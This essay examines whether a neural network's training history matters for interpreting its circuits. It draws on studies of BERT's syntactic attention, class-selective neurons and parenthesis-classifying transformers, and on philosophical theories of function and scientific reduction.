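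The prinia is an African bird that lays eggs with individual markings. European scientists assumed the markings were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested that they help the bird tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Ornithologists later found that the eggs of the parasites' favourite hosts have more distinctive markings than those of other birds, which is correlational evidence from the present day. They also found that markings are more elaborate on continents where this parasitism has a longer history, and Saphra treats each continent as a kind of checkpoint. The strongest evidence comes from host species that spread to islands without parasites, where their eggs gradually lost their intricate markings.

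Her example from AI is BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words using the words on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. If "builds" is hidden in "The bird builds nests", one head attends to the subject, "bird", and another to the object, "nests". Researchers call this syntactic attention structure. In 2019 one team showed that these heads provide a rough grammatical analysis of a sentence, and another showed that removing them damaged a model more than removing other heads. So there was already evidence from an intervention, but only on finished models. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which Saphra co-wrote, added most of the remaining evidence.

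| | Finished models | Through training |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Some heads follow grammatical relations | The structure appears abruptly, and grammatical ability jumps soon afterwards |
| Correlational | No correlation with grammatical ability across 25 seeds | No result |
| Causal | Removing these heads does more damage than removing others | Suppressing the structure lowers grammar scores, but promoting it does not raise them |

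Chen and colleagues measured the structure by picking the best head for each grammatical relation and counting how often its attention linked a word to the right partner. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs. The model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to "These patients do respect themselves" than to "These patients do respect himself", so guessing would score 50 per cent.

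They first compared 25 BERT models that differed only in their seeds. Models with more of the structure were no better at grammar or at predicting hidden words. Saphra suggests that the seeds may not have varied the structure enough for any effect to show. That is plausible, but nobody could have used the structure to pick out the better models in this group.

Three new training runs made the timing clearer. At about 20,000 steps, the structure measure rose sharply while the loss fell steeply. BLiMP scores began to jump just as the structure levelled off. Saphra, quoted in Quanta Magazine, reasons that if a structure is responsible for some function, one might expect the two to arise together. The timing in BERT fits this, but it doesn't establish a cause. A mismatch wouldn't have ruled out a connection either, since Barez and colleagues point out that an ability can appear suddenly while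 the mechanism behind it develops gradually.

Chen and colleagues therefore intervened on the training. They added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting hidden words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on the word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between two words. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure by penalising attention between grammatically related words, while a negative $\lambda$ promotes it. The results below are averaged over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

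| Training | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Structure promoted | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented the jump in grammatical ability. This is better evidence than the timing alone that the ability depends on the structure. Promoting the structure made both jumps happen earlier, but the final model was worse at predicting words and no better at grammar. Suppressing it briefly helped slightly, although the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues infer that the structure competes with another strategy, which seems to rely more on distant words, and that a model benefits from learning some of that strategy first.

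Chen and colleagues call the structure necessary for handling complex grammar, which seems too strong. The suppressed model still kept about 70 per cent of the ordinary model's lead over guessing, and they acknowledge that it develops other ways to represent some grammatical abilities. They also accept that the added term may have altered something closely related to the structure instead of the structure itself. Intervening on training can thus be ambiguous in much the same way as intervening on a finished network, because changing one thing may disturb others.

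The experiment supports the claim that BERT learns grammar better if it can form this structure. It does not establish that a finished BERT uses those heads when it prefers "themselves" to "himself", because a network could need a structure to learn something and stop using it afterwards. The most direct evidence about the finished BERT still comes from intervening on it, for example by removing heads.

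### Selective neurons

Saphra's favourite warning concerns image classifiers, in which some neurons respond strongly to a single class of image, such as cats. Researchers measure this selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all the others. The score is 0 for a neuron that treats every class alike and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. It is tempting to think that a network recognises cats by means of its cat neurons.

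Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, switched off neurons in trained networks and found that selective neurons generally mattered no more than others. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, removing the more selective neurons tended to do less damage (a correlation of -0.43). The experiment required no checkpoints and no changes to training. It did not settle the question, because other ablation studies got different results. One found that removing selective neurons made a network worse at some classes and better at others, which left its overall accuracy much the same.

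Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected that ablation only shows the effect of removing a neuron that the rest of the network has learned to work with. It cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons at all. They therefore added a term to the training loss that discouraged or encouraged selectivity. Discouraging it raised accuracy by over 2 per cent in one network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of a standard image collection. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity by more than half without losing accuracy, and almost to zero while losing about 2 per cent. Encouraging selectivity always lowered accuracy. They changed the training, but compared the networks only after it had finished.

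This left open why networks develop selective neurons at all. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a larger network through 90 epochs, or passes through the data. In its early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch and fell over the next few. Removing the selective neurons did more damage then than it did later. Strongly penalizing selectivity from the start of training made the network less accurate, but introducing the same penalty at the end of the first epoch or later made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in these layers of a finished network are left over from early training, when they helped the network learn, though the researchers don't know how.

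In the last layers, by contrast, selectivity stayed high, and throughout training, removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones. Ablating neurons in the finished network gave the same result for those layers, so it distinguished the neurons that mattered from those that did not.

Saphra told Quanta Magazine that preventing selective neurons from developing improves a network's performance. This was true on Tiny ImageNet, but it is not a general rule. In the experiments by Ranadive and colleagues, penalizing selectivity weakly from the start of training had little effect, and penalizing it strongly harmed performance.

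The case also supports the training-evidence requirement less than it first seems to. Five years before Ranadive and colleagues traced the origin of selective neurons, ablation had given researchers good reason to doubt that these neurons were especially important. The checkpoints showed why the neurons were there and justified calling them vestigial, which is a claim about the past. But the mistaken belief about cat neurons came mainly from observing what neurons respond to without intervening on them, and a defender of the own-terms view would also object to relying on observation alone.

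### Leftovers that affect unfamiliar inputs

Vestigial structure would be a more serious problem if it did nothing on the inputs researchers test but affected the model's behaviour on others. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, may have found a case. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training examples fit two possible rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the other requiring proper nesting. All the models learned to classify familiar strings almost perfectly. The researchers then tested them on strings such as ")(", which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

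Most models followed one rule or the other, to varying degrees. A few accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. They could not have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer on half of the negative examples. These few models all had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, a technique that shrinks a network's weights and may clear away unused structure. Checkpoints showed that other single-layer models had often passed through a stage that looked like the same shortcut. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut comes from a vestigial circuit that the models learned to suppress only on familiar strings.

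This remains a hypothesis, but if it is right, a researcher could be wrong to ignore a circuit even after experiments show that it makes no difference on any familiar input. That possibility is the best reason in Saphra's work for someone who cares only about the finished model to look at checkpoints. Li and colleagues discovered the shortcut without checkpoints, by giving finished models unusual strings. But researchers often don't know which unusual inputs to try, and a behavior that the model showed early in training would be a sensible thing to test for.

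The same study found the kind of correlational evidence that was missing for BERT. Models with heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. But when Li and colleagues ablated these heads, they found that some types worked against the rule. The heads helped predict what a model would do, although they were not the mechanism behind its behavior. Finding this correlation took no checkpoints, but it took hundreds of trained models that varied in depth, width, weight decay and seed. Someone judging a single large model will rarely have a comparable set of models.

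### A science of training, and trust in one explanation

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a 2026 position paper by Biderman and colleagues that Saphra also co-wrote, makes a broader case. The title refers to film-makers leaving problems on set for the editors to correct. One example is the image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men when asked for a CEO. OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to people's requests, which changed the pictures without changing the model's bias.

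Biderman and colleagues want a theory that explains why training produces the behaviour it does, and they propose three abilities as signs of progress. The easiest is predicting a property of a model from its training set-up, ideally before the run begins. A harder one is intervening when a run is heading towards an undesirable result. The hardest is designing a training procedure that reliably produces properties chosen in advance. Developers can already predict a model's loss quite well from its size and computing budget. Predicting which passages a model will memorise is harder, although partly trained checkpoints are a better guide than smaller models that have finished training. They don't treat these abilities as the goal, because someone could achieve them all without understanding training, for instance by fitting a curve to past runs.

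Biderman and colleagues reply to four kinds of critic. To engineers who think that experiments and fixes are enough, they say that success at one scale offers limited guidance at the next. To those who doubt that networks are simple enough for theory, they answer that even partial theories have been useful, and that genetics and thermodynamics use statistics to handle randomness. They object to leaving the science to automated research because it could produce better models that nobody understands. Finally, they agree with safety researchers that some harms need quick fixes, but blame the habit of patching for many recurring failures, such as jailbreaks.

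None of these critics defends the own-terms view. A person could accept all four replies and want a science of training as much as Biderman and colleagues do, while still trusting a well-tested circuit in one model. The paper has less on that kind of trust. It warns that interpretability claims can mislead if nobody confirms them across training and in different settings, but its main example is selective neurons, where ablation had already given reason for doubt. It also recommends checking whether an explanation predicts behaviour on inputs where a shortcut would fail, which requires only the finished model.

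Biderman and colleagues are more persuasive about how widely an explanation applies. They argue that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is the wrong level of description, because the neurons involved in a mechanism can change from one checkpoint to another. A detail that changes between checkpoints or seeds is of little use to a general theory of language models. But the claim about neuron 347 may be both true and important for someone deciding whether to trust a particular model, and she has no reason to doubt it just because another training run would have used a different neuron.

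## If the weights fix the behaviour, can their history still matter?

Anyone can download GPT-2 and run it without knowing how OpenAI trained it, because the weights file contains all of training's effects on the model. Defenders of the own-terms view can argue from this that training history is irrelevant to a circuit explanation.

### The screening-off argument

The argument starts from the premise that everything that happened during training, $T$, affects a model's output $y$ for an input $x$ only through the final weights $\theta$. Two models with the same weights would respond to a prompt in the same way, even if one took months to train and the other is a copy of it. Strictly, $\theta$ must also include the architecture and the list of tokens, and $x$ must include anything a chatbot looks up, but this doesn't give the training history another way to affect behaviour.

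If the premise is true, the weights and the input screen off the history from the output. In general, A screens off B from C when, once we know A, B tells us nothing more about C. Here that means

$$P(y \mid x, \theta, T) = P(y \mid x, \theta)$$

The same goes for every activation and the result of every intervention on the finished network, since these are also computed from $\theta$ and $x$.

The remaining premise is that a circuit explanation is a claim about how the weights turn inputs into outputs. If so, whether the explanation is true depends only on the weights, and someone with a full account of them would learn nothing more about its truth from their training history.

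People may judge everyday objects similarly. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a psychological theory of how people decide whether to call something a mop. Both the object's physical structure and the reason someone made it matter, but the theory predicts that the reason will have little effect once the structure is "fully specified". Similarly, a network's history adds nothing to a full account of its weights, but nobody has such an account for a large model.

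### What a summary leaves out

That may sound odd, since anyone can print the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi resolve the puzzle by treating explanations as compressions. A researcher understands the network only when she has a shorter description that lets her predict what it will do. (A zip file is short too, but reading one explains nothing, so they count only compressions that help people understand.) The indirect-object circuit assigns jobs to 26 heads and leaves out most of what GPT-2 small's 124 million weights do. Write $S(\theta)$ for a summary of this kind. The screening-off equation does not imply that

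$$P(y \mid x, S(\theta), T) = P(y \mid x, S(\theta))$$

because the history may be informative about whatever the summary omits.

Factoring large numbers is an example. The digits of a 600-digit number determine its prime factors, yet finding those factors can be extremely hard. If you watched someone make the number by multiplying two primes, you know it has exactly two prime factors. You learned this from the number's history, although in principle you could have worked it out from the digits.

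Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose a stricter standard called "explanatory faithfulness". Ordinary faithfulness compares the explanation's outputs with the network's, while explanatory faithfulness also requires the explanation's steps to match the network's activations layer by layer. Both standards cover only a stated set of inputs, so neither establishes what the network does on other inputs.

A defender of the own-terms view can still reply that anything we can learn from a network's training history about how it computes is also in its weights. That is true, so the remaining question is whether studying the training run takes less work or is more reliable than running experiments that would reveal the same fact.

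### How much can history shift the odds?

Suppose an attention head copies "Maria" in "Maria lost her keys, so the neighbours phoned". It might be following a subject rule, which copies the name of the sentence's subject, or a recency rule, which copies the latest name. The researcher has tested it only on sentences with one name, where it would pass under either rule, so if she started out thinking the two rules equally likely, she has no reason to change her mind.

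She then learns that another team trained 100 networks on the same data with different seeds, and that 80 learned the subject rule and 20 the recency rule. If her network was trained the same way and she has no reason to think it unusual, the odds that it learned the subject rule become 4 to 1.

Next she tries "Maria lent Tomas her keys, so the neighbours phoned", and the model prefers "Maria". Other parts of the network also affect the answer, so the result is not conclusive. Suppose networks with the subject rule give it 80 per cent of the time, and networks with the recency rule 8 per cent. By Bayes' theorem, she multiplies her odds by the ratio of the two:

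$$\frac{P(\text{subject} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{recency} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{4}{1} \times \frac{0.80}{0.08} = \frac{40}{1}$$

| Evidence | Odds on the subject rule | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One-name tests only | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Add the seeds | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Add the two-name test, without the seeds | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Add both | 40 to 1 | 98% |
| Add the seeds and a test ten times likelier under the recency rule | 4 to 10 | 29% |

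The seeds help, but one contrary test result outweighs them. Each further independent test could multiply the odds by ten again, whereas the seeds multiply them by four only once. When good tests are easy to run, the history soon stops mattering. It matters more when the researcher cannot run a test that distinguishes the rules, or has never thought of the recency rule and learns from the other team that a fifth of networks follow it.

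The 80 per cent figure may no longer apply if a developer has since trained the researcher's network on other data. It also depends on the other team having identified which rule each of its networks learned, presumably by testing them after training, so any fault in those tests carries over into the figure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between reasons for believing an AI model's prediction that are based on the prediction's content and extrinsic reasons, such as the model's track record or how it was trained. By analogy, the seeds are an extrinsic reason for believing the explanation, because they raise the researcher's confidence without showing her how this head works.

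### What is a head for?

The screening-off argument also rests on the assumption that a circuit explanation is only about the weights. That assumption would be false if the explanation contained words that refer to the past, and "function" may be one of them.

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. Hearts make a thumping sound as well as pumping blood, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is their function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses an example to show that this definition is too loose. If a man grips a pole and the current running through him stops him letting go, Wright's definition implies that the function of his grip is to let the current through. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others therefore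 developed the selected-effect theory, which says that a part's function is whatever effect led selection to favour parts of its type.

Robert Cummins had offered a rival, the causal-role theory, in 1975. It defines a part's function as its contribution to some activity of the system that a researcher is trying to explain, regardless of the part's history. The theories differ most over broken parts. On the selection-based theory, if selection favoured pineal glands for secreting melatonin, a gland that cannot secrete it still has that function and is malfunctioning. On the causal-role theory, the gland no longer has that function, unless one also judges it by a standard such as what most pineal glands do.

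Circuit research mostly resembles Cummins's kind of analysis, which explains an ability, such as choosing the right name, by what each part contributes to it. GPT-2's name-mover heads contribute by copying "Mary". But training may have produced these heads because copying earlier words of every kind lowered the loss. "Name mover" would then correctly describe their role in this task but misdescribe why training produced them.

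Disabling a part of a network is not enough to establish what that part currently contributes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role with an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing disturbed circuits further along, so it revealed less about the region's own function than it seemed to. They advise researchers to state what operation a part performs, and to predict which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. Researchers can do this on a finished network.

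The selected-effect theory is harder to apply to a network, because nothing in a training run has offspring. Goldstein and Levinstein think it still applies, and that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. Unlike natural selection, which works on random mutations, gradient descent calculates which change will help, but they argue that both processes create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. Neander's definition for living things refers to what a part did for an organism's ancestors, and a network has only earlier versions of itself. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson has proposed that a process counts as selection if it keeps some things in preference to others, even without copying them. By that definition, training seems to be a form of selection.

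A part can also lose its function. An emu's wings descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but some philosophers count only recent selection, so that they don't have to conclude the emu's wings are still for flying. By that rule, the selective neurons in the early layers of an image classifier had a function in the first epoch and later lost it. Recent history is also evidence about the present, because weight decay steadily shrinks weights that do nothing to lower the loss. An attention head that stays strong through a long period of weight decay has probably remained useful.

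### Mayr's warbler and the spandrels of San Marco

Biologists have long distinguished how a part works from why it exists. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He called the shortening days and a mass of cold air proximate causes, which acted on the bird's body at the time. The ultimate causes lay in the past. Warblers eat insects and would starve in a northern winter, so evolution had given them a disposition to leave. Mayr thought that biologists had not fully solved a problem until they knew both kinds of cause, but they can be sure of one without the other. An experimenter who controls the lights in an aviary can establish that day length triggers migration without knowing anything about the warblers' ancestors.

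Tinbergen's four questions make finer distinctions, but training doesn't fit neatly under any one of them. It resembles development because it shapes one individual, but it also resembles evolution because it keeps changes that lower the loss. Saphra's comparison with Darwin emphasises the resemblance to evolution. Someone who emphasised the resemblance to development would look for sensitive periods and stages of growth instead. Either way, an answer to one of Tinbergen's questions can offer clues to another without settling it.

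The best-known warning about such clues comes from Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's 1979 paper on the spandrels of San Marco. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces left where a dome rests on rounded arches. Any dome on such arches has them, and the artists who decorated the basilica in Venice made use of them. Their mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin accused fellow biologists of making the same mistake when they invented an adaptive story for every trait and replaced it with another whenever it failed.

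An attention head could have a spandrel too. Its attention weights must sum to one, so it has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant. If it attends to the first word in those cases, a researcher might suppose that training favoured the head for tracking first words, when the pattern is only a by-product of the weights having to sum to one.

This warning applies at least as much to people who rely on history as to people who ignore it. The idea that training favoured copying heads because names recur in text is itself an adaptive story. Learning that a structure began as a by-product would not show that it has no function now, since later layers may have come to use it, as the artists used the spandrels.

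### A network made by chance

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by pure coincidence, an exact physical double of a person. This Swampman would talk and act like the original but would have no past. A similar coincidence could produce a network. Suppose a random number generator writes out the weights of GPT-2 small. At 16 bits per weight, the chance is roughly one in $2^{2{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, so nobody will ever see it happen, but the case pulls the two theories of function apart. (An ordinary copy would not, because it descends from the trained original.)

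On the causal-role theory, the chance-made network has name-mover heads with the same functions as GPT-2's, and every ablation gives the same result in both networks. On the selected-effect theory, its heads have no functions. They copy names, but there is nothing they are supposed to do, so they cannot malfunction. Many philosophers extend this theory to meaning and conclude that a creature without a selection history has no thoughts about anything. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which borrows from such theories to explain how AI systems could mean something, concedes that this is "an arguably bad result".

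Fred Dretske replied that our intuitions may be at fault. He imagined a storm in a junkyard assembling a double of his old Toyota Tercel, except that its fuel gauge did not respond to the fuel level. Nobody designed this gauge to measure anything, yet we are tempted to call it broken. Nicholas Shea offers a compromise, which Landau and Keren (2026) apply to AI in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Swampman would have no settled thoughts at first, but would acquire them as he learned from success and failure. A language model made by chance, with frozen weights, might never acquire them. It might still acquire a function briefly, if Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) are right in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that learning from examples within a prompt can be enough.

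No experiment could tell the two networks apart, whichever theory is right. A good circuit explanation would therefore predict the behaviour of both equally well, so its success cannot depend on the heads having selected functions.

A network's history can still be evidence about which rule it follows. In the invented example, the researcher raised her odds to 4 to 1 because 80 per cent of networks trained on the same data had learned the subject rule. If she discovered that her network came from a random number generator, and did not know that it matched a trained one, she would have to give up that evidence, even though the weights had not changed.

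### Which words need a history?

The choice between theories of function affects even the basic vocabulary of interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) treats features as representations, meaning internal components whose function is to encode information about something external. It distinguishes a representation's vehicle, such as a direction in the activations, from its content, which is what the vehicle stands for. Interventions can show that the network uses a vehicle, but the argument over history is mainly about content.

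Take the direction that marks people's names. Each of the usual words for it has a reading that leaves the past out.

| Word | Reading that needs only the finished network | Reading that needs history |
|---|---|---|
| Detects | The direction becomes active at names, and later parts use it | Training favoured it for responding to names |
| Represents | It carries information about names that the network uses | It has the selected function of standing for names |
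| Is for | It contributes to a task the researcher has chosen | It exists because of what it did in training |
| Error | The output is false, or the part departs from its usual behaviour | The part fails to do what training favoured it for |

"Error" is hardest to apply to an internal part. Suppose the direction also becomes active at "Tuesday". It may have wrongly marked a weekday as a name, or it may have correctly marked a capitalised word. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. If a state stands for whatever causes it, then a state usually caused by dogs, but sometimes by a horse in poor light, stands for "dog or horse" and can never be wrong. Selection seems to provide a standard for error. If training favoured the direction because marking names lowered the loss, then activating at "Tuesday" is a mistake.

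But selection histories can be ambiguous too, as Fodor pointed out. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and where frogs evolved these were mostly flies. Its ancestors caught the same food whether we say they detected flies or small, dark, moving things. One reply, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that selection cannot have favoured the frog's visual system for responding to nutritional value, because the system never responded to it. The reply works only if we already know what the system responds to. For a network, we find that out by showing it weekdays and names in lower case and recording how it responds.

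The philosopher Rosa Cao objects that historical accounts fit poorly with scientific practice, since psychologists and neuroscientists posit representations freely. Interpretability researchers do the same, and most of their claims make sense on the readings in the middle column. But saying that a head is there *because* it copies names is a claim about the past, as is calling it vestigial.

### What does training favour in a language model?

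Philosophers who apply selection theories to language models disagree about what the models' states could represent. Developers train a model to predict text (pre-training), and many then adjust it using human ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting the next token sets a standard only within language, since a prediction is right if it matches the text. When raters reward truthful answers, the standard depends on how the world is, so a model trained to meet it can misrepresent the world.

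*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws a similar contrast between pre-training and fine-tuning. Pre-training stabilises a tendency to produce probable continuations, whether or not they are true, while fine-tuning tends to select against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also says it is hard to identify a function in pre-training that involves the world.

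Goldstein and Levinstein disagree, because representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text about it. They cite Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A second network, called a probe, could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The probe might have computed the board itself from a record of the moves, so the researchers also edited the activations to change a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the board, and it comes entirely from the finished network. The training history helps explain why such a representation would be useful.

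RLHF may not supply as clear a standard as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest. Raters reward answers that they *believe* are true. Where their beliefs are accurate, training favours both truth and rater approval, which leaves the same ambiguity as in the example of the frog and its flies. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that separates true statements from false ones in all her tests. It might track truth, what raters would approve of, or what people commonly write. If she knows how the developer trained the model, she knows to test for these possibilities. She can then try statements that are false but widely believed, and true ones that most raters would reject, and see how the direction classifies them.

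## Did chemistry and genetics have to wait for a lower-level theory?

Chemists worked out the periodic table and the shapes of molecules before physicists had a theory that could explain either, and geneticists predicted the results of crosses without knowing what genes were made of. Under the derivation requirement, by contrast, nobody could trust a circuit explanation until a theory of learning implied it. People who compare the study of training to physics and the study of circuits to biology should ask what chemistry and genetics gained from the level below, and when.

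### Reduction as deduction

In the mid-twentieth century the philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the standard account of how one science reduces to another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* explains, a theory reduces to a more basic one if its laws follow logically from the basic theory's laws. The two theories often use different terms, so the deduction also needs bridge laws to connect one theory's terms to the other's.

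Take a thin gas in a sealed box. If we treat it as $N$ tiny particles bouncing off the walls, Newton's mechanics implies that

$$PV = \tfrac{2}{3} N \bar{E}$$

where $P$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume and $\bar{E}$ the average energy of a particle's motion. Temperature doesn't appear, because mechanics has no such term. The bridge law is $\bar{E} = \tfrac{3}{2} kT$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is a constant. Substituting it gives $PV = NkT$, the ideal gas law. Émile Clapeyron had put that law together from experimental results in 1834, about twenty years before physicists had a convincing version of the derivation.

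Nagel also thought that an interesting reduction should "augment or correct" the older theory, and this one did. Real gases depart from the law at high pressure, and in 1873 Johannes van der Waals worked out a better law by accounting for the size of molecules and the attraction between them.

Nagel's account doesn't require the older law to be deduced before it can be trusted. He wanted the theories involved to be well established already. Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism* (1974), sides with the reductionists but still says that a reduction needs "something reasonably well worked out to reduce". Similarly, a theorist who hoped to deduce that training produces name-copying heads would first want good evidence that trained networks contain them.

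Lugg adds that basic laws are rarely enough alone. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from Newton's only approximately, and only if we also know that the Sun is much heavier than the planets and that the planets are far apart. Deriving a circuit from training dynamics would likewise require facts about the training data, and perhaps about the random seed.

### Money, pegs and jade

Some philosophers doubt that most sciences will ever reduce to physics in Nagel's sense. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, gives the example of Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. He accepts that every exchange of money is a physical event, but one may involve strings of shell beads, another dollar bills and a third a signature on a cheque. A physical description that covered every possible exchange would be a long list of things with nothing physical in common, and no law of physics is stated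 in terms of such a list. So there is no bridge law for "monetary exchange". Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for cases where different lower-level properties can realise the same higher-level one. Fodor expected it in psychology too, since a computer might share a person's psychology without having neurons.

Hilary Putnam made a related point about explanation in a 1975 essay, *Philosophy and our mental life*. His example is a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A rigid cubical peg measuring 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one, because its face is $\tfrac{15}{16}\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.33 inches, from corner to corner. Someone might calculate the same result from the positions of all the atoms, but Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. It would obscure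 the geometric reason with irrelevant detail, and it wouldn't apply to a peg made of something else.

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that an explanation with more detail than you wanted is still an explanation. The peg's atoms, unlike its colour, affect whether it fits. Discovering which ingredients of cigarette smoke cause cancer helps explain why smoking does, even if different cigarettes contain different ingredients. This seems right, and it is a good reason to want the lower-level account, but it doesn't give someone who has only a ruler any reason to doubt that the peg will fit.

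In 1992 Jaegwon Kim raised a harder problem for multiple realisation. Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we examined millions of pieces of jade, found them all green, and then learned that every piece was jadeite. We would have no evidence about the colour of nephrite, so "jade is green" would not be the well-supported law it had seemed. Kim thought that pain might be similar. If one physical state realises pain in humans and a very different one realises it in reptiles, studies of humans may tell us little about reptiles. He concluded that such categories would be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". *Emergence Unscathed*, Ron McClamrock's 1993 reply, quotes this phrase and rejects the conclusion.

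The peg shows that multiple realisation need not cause this problem. Experiments with wooden pegs are good evidence about steel ones, because both fit or get stuck for the same reason. Kim's objection therefore depends on whether the different realisations share whatever produces the result. For circuits, the objection applies mainly to general claims. If language models copy names by unrelated mechanisms, tests on one model are weak evidence about another, but they can still be good evidence about the model tested.

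### When can the detail be left out?

The philosopher James Woodward has a more usable test. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, he considers detailed variables $L$, a much smaller set of summary variables $U$, and an outcome $E$ that someone wants to explain. Both $L$ and $U$ must make a difference to $E$. The detail is then conditionally irrelevant if, once an intervention has fixed $U$, no further change to $L$ that is compatible with it changes $E$:

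$$E\big(do(U = u),\, do(L = l)\big) = E\big(do(U = u),\, do(L = l')\big)$$

for every $l$ and $l'$ compatible with $u$. This resembles the screening off of a network's history by its weights, but Woodward defines it by what happens under interventions instead of by probabilities.

Suppose a lift sounds an alarm when its load is over 300 kilograms. Here $L$ is the weight of each passenger, $U$ is their total weight, and $E$ is whether the alarm sounds.

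| Passengers (kg) | Total (kg) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 70, 80, 100 | 310 | On |
| 60, 70, 80, 80 | 290 | Off |
| 50, 75, 85, 100 | 310 | On |
| 90, 100, 120 | 310 | On |

Replacing the heaviest passenger with a lighter one turns the alarm off, so individual weights matter. But the alarm stays on if we swap in different passengers with the same total weight. If every such swap has the same result, we can explain the alarm by the total weight and ignore who was in the lift. The total doesn't explain everything about the lift, since whether the floor tilts depends on where people stand. If the sensor were under one corner, the total might not explain the alarm either, and we would find that out by moving people around.

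Woodward's own examples include gases and chemistry. Once we know a gas's temperature, the motions of individual molecules are irrelevant to its pressure, at least to a good approximation. Without nuclear forces there would be no stable atoms, but once we know a nucleus's mass and charge, further detail about those forces is irrelevant to most chemical behaviour. Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on what we want to explain. For example, explaining how much heat it takes to warm a gas requires quantum mechanics.

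The test doesn't show that the higher-level explanation is better. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's approach to causation can't show this because it puts too few limits on the choice of variables. In *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018), Woodward answers with the modest claim that leaving out irrelevant detail is permissible. In *Reductionism* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky says that levels belong to our models, and that we describe a Boeing 747 without mentioning quarks because calculating with quarks would take far too long. Woodward agrees that computational limits help explain why people use summaries. But whether a particular summary is good enough depends on the system, as the badly placed sensor shows.

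A theory can pass the test and still be reducible. Even if all its laws followed from a lower-level theory, it might account for its own subject without extra information from the lower level. Multiple realisation does not guarantee a pass either, because two realisations of the same property may have different effects.

A circuit explanation can imply a claim of this kind. If a copying head affects the answer only through the name it passes on, changing its activations but not that name should not change the answer. Researchers can test this on the finished network, provided they can tell which changes preserve the name. Real circuits are unlikely to pass the test perfectly, since even GPT-2's indirect-object circuit fell 13 per cent short of the whole model. Woodward allows weaker claims of near irrelevance, or of irrelevance over the values that usually occur. Anyone who relies on these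 should report how large the exceptions are and where they arise.

### Chemistry before quantum mechanics

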